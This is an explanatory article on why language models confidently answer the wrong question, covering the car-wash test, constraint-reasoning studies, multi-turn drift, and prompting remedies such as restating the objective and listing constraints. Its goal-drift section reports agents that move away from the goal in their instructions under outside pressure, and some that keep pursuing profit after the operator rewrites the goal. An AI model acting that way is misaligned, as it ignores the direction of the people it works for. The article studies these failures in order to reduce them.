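# Restating the problem and checking assumptions to catch confident reasoning errors by language models in professional work

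## How a language model comes to answer the wrong question with confidence

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Professionals now use these models to draft, calculate and advise. The models sometimes misread what a task is for and then reason smoothly to an answer that does not serve that purpose, a failure that is hard to notice.

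The best-known example spread across social media in February 2026. A user says he wants to wash his car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks the model whether to walk or drive. He has to drive, because the car must be at the car wash. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the question to a post in which four chat assistants all recommended walking. People pasted the question into other chatbots and shared screenshots, but their results differed. Opper, a company that gives its customers access to many models through one gateway, later suggested that users' saved memories and settings might explain the differences.

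Wunderlich put the question to 53 models under uniform conditions for Opper's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, asking each to choose "walk" or "drive" and give its reasoning. On a single run, 11 models chose driving. Over ten runs each, five chose driving every time, 15 some of the time and 33 never. Of 10,000 people given the same choice, 71.5% chose driving, so the question is a little harder for humans than it looks. Opper has a commercial interest here, since it sells tools for supplying models with extra context, which the article recommends as a remedy. The question also has little further use as a test. Marina Danilevsky, a research scientist at IBM, says in IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* that models have since learned it.

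### Framing errors and reasoning drift

The wrong answers to the car-wash question contain few false statements. In Opper's *10x run results*, one model chose walking ten times out of ten, explaining that the distance is short, walking saves fuel, and nobody has to look for parking. These reasons are all true, but the model had solved a different problem, which was how best to move a person 50 metres.

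A framing error is a mistake about which problem to solve. The model may pursue the wrong objective. It may miss an implicit constraint, an unstated condition that must hold for an answer to work, such as the presence of the car. Or it may accept a false premise that the request states or takes for granted. In reasoning drift, the model's reasoning moves away from the real task, either after an early misreading or gradually over a long exchange, while the text stays coherent and confident.

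Calculation slips and invented facts are different from answering the wrong question, and the procedures in the following sections do not target them. Suppose an accountant asks a model for this year's depreciation on a company's delivery vans. If the model multiplies wrongly, the accountant can find the error with a spreadsheet, and if it cites a tax rule that does not exist, a search will show that. But if the company leases the vans and only the leasing firm is entitled to depreciate them, the answer is useless even when the arithmetic is correct and the rule is real, and checking it line by line will not reveal the problem. Some researchers use the word "hallucination" for all of these errors. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) applies it to answers that violate a constraint in the prompt as well as to made-up facts. The distinction matters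 when choosing a check, because looking up facts does not correct a misread task.

Some people blamed the question rather than the models. One social media user quoted by IBM called it a "stupid and unclear example", and others thought a good assistant should have asked why the user was going to the car wash. Chris Hay of IBM replied that constant clarifying questions would quickly become annoying. The complaint is somewhat fair for a single trick question, but much less so for the tests described below, in which the prompt states the deciding condition and models still get the answer wrong.

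### How a model writes, and why a misreading persists

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. To produce an answer, it takes in all the text so far and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, and adds it to the end. The process repeats with the longer text until the answer is complete.

A model's context is the text available to it at each step, including the user's request, any accompanying documents, and everything the model has written so far. In commercial products, it usually also includes a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that an organisation places before the user's request. A firm can use the system prompt to tell the model to begin every answer by stating the objective. Wunderlich used no system prompt, and Li and colleagues omitted one in nearly all their tests,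 so a product with elaborate standing instructions may behave differently from the models they tested.

The model's own words therefore affect what it writes next. If an answer begins by observing that 50 metres is a very short distance, the model has to continue that text, and texts that begin that way mostly go on to recommend walking. Each further sentence about fuel or exercise makes that recommendation more likely. The model does not ordinarily keep a separate record of the user's purpose to check the draft against. It can still change direction, since it could write a sentence about where the car is at any step, but such a sentence fits less naturally the longer the text favours walking. Even mentioning the right consideration may not be enough. Wunderlich records that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that driving might make sense if the car had to go through the wash anyway, and then chose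 walking.

The order of writing matters for the same reason. Premature commitment means settling on an answer before writing out the considerations that should decide it. Once the model has written "walk", the explanation that follows serves only to support that answer.

Later corrections from the user are added to the same context, where the earlier text still influences the model's answer. IBM describes a comic video in which Phil Nguyen told chatbots about a cup with a sealed top and an open bottom, which is just an upside-down cup. ChatGPT judged it a novelty item. When Nguyen turned the cup the right way up on camera, ChatGPT concluded that it must be reversible. The video is a joke rather than an experiment, but it shows what drift looks like to a user, as the model fits every new fact into its first interpretation.

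Fluent wording does little to reveal a misread task, because the same process produces it whether the reading is right or wrong. Perplexity's model Sonar is the oddest case in Wunderlich's records. On the single run it correctly chose driving, but its reason was that walking burns calories, producing food uses energy, and a 50-metre walk therefore pollutes more than the drive. In each of the next ten runs it wrote the same essay but concluded that the user should walk. The reasoning was bad in all eleven runs, and a reader who judged the essay by its polish could not have told the right answer from the ten wrong ones.

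Developers have tried to reduce hasty answers by training some models, called reasoning models, to write out their working before the visible answer. Many products let the user set how much of this "thinking" the model does. Hay thought the models that failed the car-wash question were typically small or had thinking switched off. Wunderlich's scores only partly support him. The reasoning version of Grok 4.1 correctly chose driving in eight of ten runs and the ordinary version in none, but Kimi K2 Thinking chose it in only two of ten and Sonar Reasoning Pro in none. The model generates its working token by token, as it does the answer, and the working can start from the same misreading.

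### How researchers measured the failure

A chosen word shows only which option came out ahead. Li and colleagues wanted to see by how much, so they took seven open-weight models (models whose internal numbers anyone can download), placed the marker "Final:" directly after the question, and read off the probability of each answer as the next word. Their score is

s = log p(WALK) − log p(DRIVE)

A score of zero means even odds, a positive score favours walking, and each additional point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. With the car wash 100 metres away, six of the seven models favoured walking in all six wordings of the question. Their average scores ranged from +2.2 (odds of about nine to one) to +13.8 (about a million to one). These models favoured the wrong answer before they had written any reasoning. Because the method also prevents reasoning models from working through the problem first,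 it measures an initial inclination, which may differ from the answer a user would receive.

The researchers then varied the distance over 14 steps from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where it makes sense to walk if the shop is near and drive if it is far. If the need for the car governed the decision, the car-wash scores would stay below zero, favouring driving, at every distance, but they did not. In all seven models the car-wash curve fell with distance in the same shape as the coffee curve (correlations of 0.80 to 0.97), but was 2.0 to 10.1 points lower on average. Qwen3-32B first favoured driving to the coffee shop at 5 kilometres and to the car wash at 2 kilometres. The need for the car made the models favour driving more, but distance still decided the answer. Part of that effect may be superficial, since the coffee question doesn't mention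 a car and mentioning one could itself make driving more probable.

The exception, GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving in all six wordings, so it would have passed a test that scored only whether its answers were right. Its preference for walking falls with distance, as it does for the other models. But it only slightly favoured walking for coffee 10 metres away (+0.9), so a shift of 2.5 points was enough to change its answer to driving. With a tyre shop in place of the car wash, it got two of six wordings wrong, and in Wunderlich's test it chose driving in only one run of ten. Models handled some other constraints better. When Li and colleagues varied the price at a cheaper shop that could not do the job, five of six models avoided that shop at every price.

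To find out how common the failure is, the same group wrote a stress test of 500 prompts and ran it on 14 models. In 142 of the prompts, an obvious cue (nearness, speed, low cost or a suggestive name) points to one option, but an unstated constraint rules it out. Average accuracy on these prompts was 84.2%, but it varied considerably with the kind of constraint.

| Kind of constraint | Example | Average accuracy |
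|---|---|---|
| Presence: an object must be at the destination | The car at the car wash | 61.5% |
| Procedural: a missing step or a time window blocks the plan | The shop has closed | 81.7% |
| Scope: the service does not offer what the user needs | Tyre repair at a petrol station | 83.9% |
| Capability: the means cannot do the job | Carrying a sofa home on foot | 91.0% |
| Validity: a precondition fails | Driving on a flat tyre | 93.3% |

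Presence constraints were the hardest kind for 12 of the 14 models. GPT-5.4 got 60.6% of them right, Claude Sonnet 4.5 60.0% and Llama 4 Scout 29.4%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 91.1%. On 19 scenarios that came in three versions, accuracy fell from 84.3% with a weak cue to 76.1% with a medium one and 70.0% with a strong one, which is consistent with the distance curves. Another language model graded the answers, and two human annotators agreed with its grades 89.7% of the time.

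Accuracy averaged 93.1% on the 27 scenarios set at work, against 76.4% for shopping, which may offer some reassurance about professional use. But Li and colleagues caution that such differences partly reflect which constraints occur in which setting, and the scenarios are far simpler than a legal or clinical file. A model may also score well just by favouring the cautious option everywhere. Only a paired test exposes this habit, because it poses each case twice, once with the constraint in force and once with it removed.

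Language models can choose the wrong option even when the prompt contains the facts that rule it out. Hu and colleagues tested four models on 500 everyday scenarios of this kind, each with two options. In one, a user needs to document a toll error for payroll. Payroll scans receipts, while the toll agency requires the original for a refund. The user should give payroll a copy, but a model recommended the original. DeepSeek V3.2 in its non-reasoning mode got 36.4% of the 500 wrong, Claude Sonnet 4.6 16.2%, GPT-5.2 8.8% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 3.6%. On 211 of the questions, at least one of the four models was wrong. Such failures were more common on rebates, warranties and refunds, affecting 38 of 69 questions. The researchers used GPT to write the scenarios and Claude to help filter and vary them, and they chose cues likely to mislead, so the percentages do not estimate how often a model errs in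 ordinary use.

### Whether the model has the information and fails to use it

A model that misses a constraint might lack the relevant knowledge, or it might have the knowledge but not use it in the decision. The difference matters in practice because a reminder helps only if the model can use it.

A second test by Hu and colleagues examines this through the models' answers. Each of its 2,925 questions describes a scientist in terms that fit two candidates, then adds one fact that excludes one of them. The researchers also asked two separate questions about the deciding facts. On its low thinking setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the wrong scientist 23.9% of the time, and in about 61% of those cases it had answered both separate questions correctly. Its error rate fell to 0.17% when the prompt included full profiles of both candidates. Without the profiles, a higher thinking setting reduced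 the error rate from 23.9% to 6.2%, but for Gemini 3.1 Pro the higher setting raised it from 2.5% to 3.15%.

Hu and colleagues attribute the failures to how often associations appear in training text. In their account, short distances are linked with walking far more often than car washes are linked with driving, and models follow the more common association. This remains a hypothesis because they cannot inspect the training data of commercial models. Their tests also gave little support to the simplest version of it. Models did not simply favour the more famous scientist, and they erred less often when the wrong candidate was the more famous one. The researchers think the errors come from particular associations, such as one between a person and an award.

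They also tried to detect the wrong answers automatically, using a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. Methods that look for signs of uncertainty, such as disagreement between repeated answers, scored only 0.53 to 0.58 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A checker that could compare the answer with both full profiles scored 0.987.

In *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) first examined two open-weight models with a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, which are the numbers each layer passes to the next. If a probe can tell from the activations whether a constraint applies, they contain that information in readable form. The researchers used 100 scenarios, each in a version with the constraint and a version without it, and tested the probe on scenarios not used in training. At the best layer, it identified the version correctly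 94.5% of the time in Qwen3-14B and 88.0% in GPT-OSS-20B. But the strength of the signal was only weakly correlated with how far the model leaned towards the right answer (0.125 and 0.224).

A probe can detect information in a model without showing that it affects the answer, so the researchers also used activation patching. They ran the model on a prompt that explicitly stated the constraint and saved one layer's activations at the last token. Then they ran it on the ordinary prompt, replaced the same activations with the saved ones, and measured whether the answer changed. In Qwen3-14B, the right answer's lead over the tempting one grew from 1.40 to 7.78 on the logarithmic scale used above, which multiplies the odds by nearly 600. Prompts without the constraint shifted by only 0.84. In GPT-OSS-20B, the same patch changed the lead by only 0.07.

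Li, Krishnan and Padman conclude that the models represent the constraint but fail to use it in the decision. That is plausible for Qwen3-14B. The null result for GPT-OSS-20B is harder to interpret, because they patched a single layer and the decision may depend on several. The probe results for both models also have a weakness. The researchers built their pairs from the scenarios of the 500-prompt stress test and report no check that the two versions differ only in the constraint. When the group later audited 100 of the stress test's own rewrites, just four came close to that standard, and the two versions differed in length by ten words on average. In the car-wash pair, for example, the user in the rewrite is going to collect a gift card for a friend's birthday. A probe could score well by detecting references to birthdays and gift cards, even if the model had no representation of the constraint.

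The distance curves and the scientist questions, neither of which depends on probes, also support the general claim that models often have the relevant information in some form but give it too little weight. A behavioural result from the same study is more directly useful. When the researchers added one sentence stating the constraint, accuracy on the affected scenarios rose in all 14 models they tested, from 76% to 94% in Qwen3-14B, though by less than one percentage point in Gemini. But the researchers already knew which sentence to add, and a user who knew that would have little need for the procedure.

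### The procedures

Each procedure below is meant to put the missing consideration in writing, so that the model or a person can act on it. The sample prompts show the general form of each request, and their wording has not been tested.

- Restating the objective: "Before you answer, state in one sentence what I need to have achieved when this is done."
- Listing implicit constraints: "List the conditions that I have not mentioned but that must hold for your answer to work."
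- Questioning premises: "Which statements in my request might be false, and what would you need to know to be sure?"
- Requesting counterexamples: "Describe a realistic case in which following this recommendation would fail."
- Review by a second model: "Here are a request and an answer. Work out what the request requires, then check whether the answer delivers it."
- Review by a professional: "Write a half-page note for the reviewing engineer with the objective, your assumptions and the points you could not verify."

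## Restating the objective before answering and during long work

Restating the objective means having the model write a sentence saying what a task must achieve, and for whom, before it works on the answer. That sentence becomes part of the context for the answer, and it is short enough for a busy person to check.

The user first sends the request with its documents and asks the model to restate the objective in a sentence without answering yet. The user then checks that sentence against what they need and corrects any errors in writing. Finally, the model reasons through the request and gives its conclusion last.

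A useful restatement describes the result the work should produce and the person who will rely on it, preferably in words the request did not use. In the earlier example, an accountant wants depreciation figures for the delivery vans. If the model writes "calculate this year's depreciation on the vans", it has only copied the request and given her nothing to check. A restatement such as "work out what the company may deduct on this year's tax return for the vans it owns" lets her see the assumption about ownership and correct it if it is wrong.

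Many users will skip the confirmation and ask the model to restate the objective and answer in one reply, which is quicker. The experiments on restating described below tested only this version. No user in them read and corrected the objective, so the case for the confirmation step is based on common sense rather than measurement.

### Restating and reframing

Restating keeps the task the same and makes its purpose explicit. Reframing changes how the user presents the task to the model, for instance by wording it neutrally, asking a more general question first, or trying several framings and comparing the answers. Both ideas draw on prompting methods from 2023.

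In *Rephrase and Respond*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4, when asked whether Mother Teresa was born in an even month, sometimes took "even month" to mean a month with an even number of days. To prevent such misreadings, they told the model to reword and expand each question and then answer it, all in one reply. GPT-4's average accuracy over ten tasks rose from 65.0% to 89.8%, and four other wordings of the instruction did nearly as well. The gains varied widely, with accuracy rising from 21.4% to 86.8% on joining the last letters of four names but only from 84.1% to 85.5% on a standard set of commonsense questions. Weaker models gained less, and two of them got slightly worse at judging whether sentences about sport were plausible.

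Deng and colleagues also tried a two-step version, in which one model rephrases the question and the same or another model answers it. The first prompt tells the model to keep all the information in the original question, and the answering model receives both versions. Providing both is worth copying in any workflow that uses restating, because a restatement that replaces the request can lose one of its conditions.

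Step-back prompting has the model answer a more general question before the specific one. *Take a Step Back* (Zheng, Mishra and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a physics problem about the pressure of a gas whose temperature and volume both change. The model first names the principle involved, here the ideal gas law, and then applies it. This raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM 2 from 66.4% to 73.2% on school physics questions and from 70.9% to 81.8% on chemistry questions. GPT-4 gained 15 points on physics over direct answering, but simply telling it to think step by step helped nearly as much, scoring 82.9% against 84.5% for stepping back.

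In the same study, Zheng and colleagues also counted the errors that stepping back introduced, which studies rarely do. On the physics questions, they put the errors it corrected at 20.5% and the new errors it introduced at 11.9%. If both figures are shares of all the questions, as the size of the net gain suggests, stepping back introduced about three errors for every five it corrected. Most of the remaining errors came from the model's reasoning after it had found the right principle.

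Neutral wording addresses a different problem, which is that a familiar label can prompt a stock answer. Ong (2026), in *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models*, tested this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect, and their combined choices determine how long each spends in prison. Ong also wrote a flipped version that swapped the consequences of "cooperate" and "defect". A model that reads the rules should swap its choices accordingly. Ong ran each version 20 times on GPT-4o and on Mistral-Nemo, a smaller open-weight model, and recorded the first move.

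When the prompt named the game, both models cooperated every time under both sets of rules. Their written reasoning cited tit-for-tat, a well-known strategy that opens by cooperating, and did not account for the changed penalties. When the prompt left out the game's name but kept the prisoners and the words "cooperate" and "defect", GPT-4o defected in 14 of 20 flipped games if it answered directly, but in only seven if it reasoned first. When it reasoned, it recognised the game and filled in some of the usual penalties from memory. The difference is suggestive at most, but it is a reason not to assume that more reasoning corrects a wrong reading. In the neutral wording, players chose X or Y and lost dollars. With this wording and reasoning, GPT-4o's rate of choosing the option that stood for "defect" rose from 5% under the standard rules to 100% under the flipped ones, and Mistral-Nemo's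 rose from 11% to 75%.

Ong recommends symbolic, neutral task descriptions wherever possible. This suits tasks whose rules are all in the prompt. For example, a lawyer who suspects that a clause headed "Limitation of liability" actually extends liability could remove the heading and ask what the clause does. But the advice works poorly for the car-wash question, because the model needs the everyday words "wash my car" to infer that the car must make the trip. Neutral wording removes useful associations along with false ones, and many professional requests depend on the useful ones. The evidence is also thin, since it comes from one game and two models, neither of them a reasoning model.

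Comparing several framings can show whether the wording is determining the answer. GPT-4o's replies to the flipped game changed with the wording, so a user who had tried all three versions would have known that something was wrong. Agreement between framings is much weaker evidence that the answer is right, since most of the models Li and colleagues tested favoured walking under every wording of the car-wash question.

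### What the instruction adds when a model already reasons

The gains of 2023 came from models that tended to answer at once, and any instruction that makes such a model write something first may help it. *ReasonLab* (2026) compares prompting techniques on multiple-choice questions. Five of them beat direct answering by between 3.9 and 4.7 percentage points. The comparison could not distinguish the five from one another, although they ranged from a single clause assigning a role to a scaffold in which the model writes three worked examples. The proposed explanation is that all five get the model to write out a derivation before it answers. The gain disappeared on models that reason without being told to.

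If that explanation is right, part of the benefit Deng and colleagues measured came from writing anything at all before the answer. Written working would probably help with joining letters even if the question were already clear. *ReasonLab* also identifies a risk that applies to restating. The text a model generates about a question can be wrong, and the model then answers a question it has partly rewritten.

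Reasoning models may also restate the request without being told to. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) tests including the prompt twice. When the models reasoned step by step, repetition gave five wins, one loss and 22 ties. The paper's explanation is that the reasoning often begins by repeating parts of the prompt anyway. But repeating the words of a request doesn't amount to stating its purpose. A reasoning model can copy "should I walk or drive" into its working and then compare walking with driving without considering the purpose of the trip.

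Telling a reasoning model to "think step by step" adds little, because the model already does this. It is more useful to tell the model who will use the answer and what the answer must achieve, since it may not have that information and can't reliably infer it by thinking longer.

### A direct test of writing down the task

*Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) examines why InterviewMate, a system that coaches people during job interviews, answered "drive" to the car-wash question when the standalone chatbots answered "walk". Jo, an independent researcher who works on InterviewMate, wanted to know which of the several layers in its system prompt was responsible.

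The February experiment tested one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on one question about a car wash 100 metres away. Jo asked the question 20 times under each of six sets of instructions. The main set was based on STAR, a scheme that job candidates use to structure their answers, and told the model to set out the Situation, the Task (what needs to be accomplished), the Action and the Result, in that order. Another set gave the model facts about the user, a woman called Sarah who is at home with her Honda Civic parked in the driveway. When the model answered wrongly, Jo asked, "How will I get my car washed if I am walking?"

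| Instructions given before the question | Chose driving at first | Corrected itself when challenged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Role of expert adviser | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Role and facts about the user | 6 of 20 | 14 of 14 |
| Role and STAR | 17 of 20 | 2 of 3 |
| Role, STAR and facts | 19 of 20 | 0 of 1 |
| Role, STAR, facts and retrieved background | 20 of 20 | (no failures) |

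The role slowed the replies and changed none of the answers. The facts helped a little. They gave the car's location, but the model still had to work out that the car had to move, whereas the sentence that Li, Krishnan and Padman added to their prompts stated that constraint.

Jo attributes the effect of STAR to the Task line. In all 17 successful replies, that line was about the car, as in "Get your car to the car wash". In the three failures it was about the person, as in "Get yourself and your car to the car wash efficiently". That wording still mentions the car, but "yourself" and "efficiently" turn the task back into a question of how someone should travel. That explanation fits the way models write, but the pattern would look the same if the model was already leaning towards an answer and worded the Task line to suit it. To tell which explanation is right, a researcher would have to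 write the Task line by hand and check whether the answers followed it. The pattern is useful to users either way, because a restatement that has shifted to the wrong subject is an early warning of a wrong answer.

The last column of the table suggests a cost. Without STAR, the model corrected 53 of its 54 wrong answers when challenged, and with STAR it corrected two of four. Jo's explanation is that a wrong answer with a full structured argument behind it is harder to abandon than a loose one, because the argument remains in the context. It is a plausible idea resting on four failures, and the challenge gave the model a broad hint. (What happens when a user merely asks a model to look again is a matter for the section on review by a model.)

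With only 20 runs per condition, the 95% intervals are wide, at about 62% to 97% for 17 successes and 12% to 54% for 6. The advantage of STAR over the added facts is still fairly secure for this question and this model. Jo also attributes ten percentage points to the facts and five to the retrieved background, but those gains, from 17 to 19 to 20 successes, amount to two runs and one run, which is too few to be secure.

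The larger weakness is that Jo did not run a paired test, which would have included a second version where walking was the right answer. Without one, a prompt that only made Claude more likely to recommend driving would have scored just as well. The next section describes a paired test of a related instruction, which tells the model to break the goal down into what it requires.

### The same instruction inside a longer prompt

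A few weeks later, InterviewMate answered "walk". Its system prompt still included STAR but had grown to more than 60 lines as features accumulated. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) compares the original and full prompts on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the original ten-line prompt, which also included STAR, the model answered correctly in 20 of 20 runs and then in 100 of 100. With the full product prompt, it answered correctly in 0 of 20 runs for one user profile and 6 of 20 for another.

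The contrast is far too large to be due to chance, and it is the most practically important result in the two studies. Organisations rarely use a ten-line prompt. They add sensible rules about tone, length and format, and a procedure that worked when first tested can stop working even though it is still in the prompt.

Jo attributes the failure to the model giving its answer before its reasoning, which the product prompt encouraged by telling it to lead with specifics. In one manual trial, an unusually clear case of premature commitment, the reply opened with "Short answer: Walk." It then worked through STAR, noted that the car had to be driven there, and ended by recommending driving. The first line matters most in an interview because the user sees the words as they appear.

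The trial used a different profile and an additional copy of the STAR instructions, and the 40 counted runs look different. With the first profile, none of the 20 replies mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash. If the model had been reasoning correctly but too late, the constraint should have appeared after the wrong answer. With the second profile, seven replies mentioned it, but only two of those recommended driving, so the answer-first account could explain the other five. The remaining four correct answers recommended driving without mentioning the constraint.

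Several other things changed along with the order of writing. The product prompt told the model to answer as a job candidate in an interview, asked for 30 to 60 words in most answers, and included a long list of rules about quoting exact figures. A model limited to 60 words may never write out the four STAR steps. The product's Task line also asked for "the goal or constraint", which should have helped. Jo fairly describes the overall effect as dilution by competing instructions, but the design does not show which instruction caused it. A researcher could find out by removing the instructions one at a time.

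Jo deserves credit for publishing the second study, which withdraws the first study's suggestion that the results supported InterviewMate's design. But Jo did not run Sonnet 4.6 without any instructions, so we can't tell how much STAR contributed to the perfect score. The model also ran with extended thinking off. A model that reasons before its visible reply might suffer less from an instruction to answer first, because it would already have written its reasoning. Both studies also cover only one question and one family of models.

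It makes sense for an organisation to test the restating instruction inside the complete system prompt and look for instructions that conflict with it. Many firms want the conclusion at the top of a document, but the model doesn't have to write it first. The model can add a summary at the top after finishing the analysis, or software can move the last paragraph there.

### Long conversations

In the cases so far, the model has had the whole request from the start. In ordinary work, people often explain what they want bit by bit, and the model starts answering before they have finished.

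Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured how much that hurts performance. They took 600 complete instructions from six kinds of task, including writing code, querying databases, solving arithmetic problems and summarising documents, and split each into pieces. One problem asks how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before he is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the numbers and mentions the melting in later messages, with at most one piece in each. Another language model played the user. The researchers ran each instruction ten times on each of 15 models, and simulated more than 200,000 conversations in total.

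Performance fell for every model, by 39% on average, compared with when the models received the full instruction at once. The models kept 95% of their original performance when the researchers put all the pieces into one message as a list, so cutting up the text does not explain the drop. The conversations also gave the models some advantage, since they could answer several times and a conversation ended as soon as an answer was correct.

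The models mainly became less consistent. Their best runs got only 16% worse, while the gap between good and bad runs of the same instruction more than doubled, to about 50 points. Minimizing the randomness of the models' word choice did little to reduce the gap.

The researchers trace the failure to early answers. A model that lacks a detail tends to assume one, propose a full solution, and then treat its assumption much like something the user has said. The performance of both reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, declined about as much as that of the others. Their replies were a third longer on average, and longer replies contained more assumptions. The decline did not appear in tasks that divide cleanly into parts. Two models translated a document just as well when it arrived two sentences at a time, because a later sentence seldom changes how to translate an earlier one.

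The obvious remedy is to repeat the requirements, and Laban and colleagues tested this in two ways on four of the tasks. In one, the user restated all the requirements in a final message. In the other, the user repeated all the earlier requirements with each new one.

| How the model received the instruction | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All the pieces, in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
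| One piece per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per message, then a full recap | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| One piece per message, repeating the earlier ones each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |

The final recap recovered roughly half of what the models had lost, and the running repetition recovered 31% for the smaller model and 18% for the larger. The recap message (fourth row) contains the same requirements as the single list (second row), yet the scores after it are 14 to 18 points lower. The difference is probably due to the preceding conversation, which still contains the model's earlier attempts.

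The experiments tested models from 2025 or earlier with simulated users, so the exact percentages may not hold for a current product. The researchers think real conversations go worse, because real users wander off the subject and may never supply the last piece of information. But real users also object when an answer is plainly wrong, which the simulated users weren't set up to do.

### Wrong answers that stay in the context

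A more recent paper, *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026), isolates the effect of earlier answers. The researchers planted wrong answers in the context and compared the results with those from asking the same question on its own, which is effectively a fresh start. Some wrong answers appeared as the model's own earlier replies, with the user repeating the question without complaint. Others appeared as the user's suggestion.

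The researchers tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On 43 problems about geometric shapes, accuracy fell by an average of 37% when a wrong answer appeared in the model's earlier replies and by 39% when the user suggested it. On programming problems, accuracy fell by 36% and 45%. However, the researchers had chosen programming problems that each model had failed on its first attempt, and performance on such problems may be unusually fragile.

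In smaller open-weight models, one earlier mistake lowered accuracy by 10 to 42%, and five lowered it by 24 to 62%. After ten repetitions, the planted answer made up 75% to 99% of the wrong answers that seven such models gave on a difficult science test, even though the researchers had picked it at random from the wrong options. The answers also became more uniform from run to run, so a user who regenerated the reply to check it would have been wrongly reassured by the agreement. A model's ability to solve a problem unaided was a poor predictor of whether it would resist a planted error.

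The test shows that a wrong answer can do harm just by being in the conversation. A mistaken hint from the user did as much harm as the model's own mistakes, which gives users a reason to keep their own guess out of the request. However, the planted conversations are artificial, since few users would ask the same question five times without comment, and the test did not include a user who marks the earlier answer as wrong.

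### Goal drift in agents

An agent is a model that pursues a task over many steps, using tools and reading the results. Its context fills up with its own actions, so it has more chances to stray from the objective. Researchers call it goal drift when an agent's behaviour moves away from the goal in its instructions.

The *Technical Report* (2025) on goal drift in language model agents was an early evaluation that covered contexts of more than 100,000 tokens. All the agents drifted further from their goal when the task was long, required them to adapt, and put them under pressure to pursue something else. There was also evidence that the agents increasingly continued earlier patterns as the context grew.

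Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models. Each agent manages a fictional fund, and its system prompt tells it to maximise profit. Messages from stakeholders and items of news press it to buy environmentally friendly stocks instead. The researchers calculate drift at each step as

drift = ½ − ½ × (S − M) / T

where S is the money in stocks that serve the stated goal, M is the money in stocks that work against it, and T is the total budget. When the whole budget is invested, this is just the share in the wrong stocks, so 0 is perfect adherence and 1 is complete drift.

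Over 30 steps, all the newer models showed practically no drift, while the older GPT-4o-mini drifted. This suggests that a current agent that starts with a clear goal can keep to it for some time, even under pressure. But when Menon and colleagues gave the newer models a log of 30 steps in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted and let them continue for ten more, only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction, and the thinking versions of Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but did not fully return to it. Results from a second setting, in which the agent set the order of patients in an emergency department, suggested that the effect depends heavily on the kind of task.

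In one variation, the researchers clarified the objective by explicitly stating that the agent had to use its entire budget, including stocks it already held. GPT-5-mini could not follow the goal perfectly under the vaguer prompt but did so consistently under the explicit one. Most of the other models improved slightly or not at all, and Gemini 2.5 Flash got marginally worse. GPT-5-mini is a reasoning model, so this is some evidence that stating the objective more fully can help where an instruction to think would be redundant.

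In another variation, the researchers rewrote the system prompt after 15 steps to ask for low emissions instead of profit, but left the history in place. The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal at once, as did Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking turned on. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without thinking consistently kept pursuing profit despite the new instruction.

In a longer simulation, where the agent had to move from an environmental phase to a profit phase, several models put new money into profitable stocks but left the old environmental ones in the portfolio. Agents that work on documents or code are likely to do something similar. For example, an agent that learns halfway through that a report is for the board rather than engineers may write the new chapters for the board and leave the old ones unchanged. A revised objective should therefore cover existing work as well as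 new work.

### When to restate and when to start again

Restating the objective at the start takes little effort and helps most when a request doesn't state its purpose. During long work, good times to repeat it are after the user adds or changes a requirement, before the model produces something others will rely on, and when one agent hands over to another. Repeating it in every message helped the two models that Laban and colleagues tested only slightly, and it makes a long context longer.

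Once the model has given a wrong answer based on a misreading, starting a fresh context is better than correcting it in the same conversation. A correction leaves the wrong answer in the context, and the recap figures show that even a complete list of requirements does not fully make up for that. A fresh context is also better when the objective changes, unless the user knows that the model switches reliably. It helps less while the user is still working out what the task is, but it is then worth telling the model to hold back a full solution until it has all the requirements.

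Laban and colleagues suggest asking the model to consolidate everything the user has said so far, then starting a new conversation with the result. They tested new conversations with their own accurate lists, not with summaries written by a model that had already gone wrong. Such a summary may present the model's assumptions as the user's requirements, so the user has to check it against what they asked for.

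The accountant's corrected brief would give the objective (the deduction available on this year's tax return for the vans), the fact that the company leases them, the lease agreement itself and the form in which she needs the answer. It would leave out the depreciation schedule the model first produced. If she needs to rule out that approach, she can state the reason in a sentence without pasting in the figures. For an agent, the equivalent is to pass on the brief and the current state of the files, but not the full log. Menon and colleagues did not test that handover, but the drift passed from one model to the next through the log.

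Starting a new conversation also leaves behind whatever was correct in the old one. Users can limit this loss by carrying over facts and partial results that they have verified themselves.

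## Listing the implicit constraints

A correct statement of the objective can still leave out a condition that the answer depends on. An accountant may confirm that she wants "the amount the company may deduct for its delivery vans this year" without the question of who owns the vans coming up. Listing the implicit constraints means having the model write down, before it reaches any conclusion, what must be true for an answer to achieve the objective.

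1. The model lists the conditions that must hold for the goal to succeed, without answering yet.
2. It marks each condition as stated in the request, inferred from it, or unknown.
3. The user, or a model with access to the documents, checks the conditions that could change the answer.
4. The model decides, using the results of those checks.

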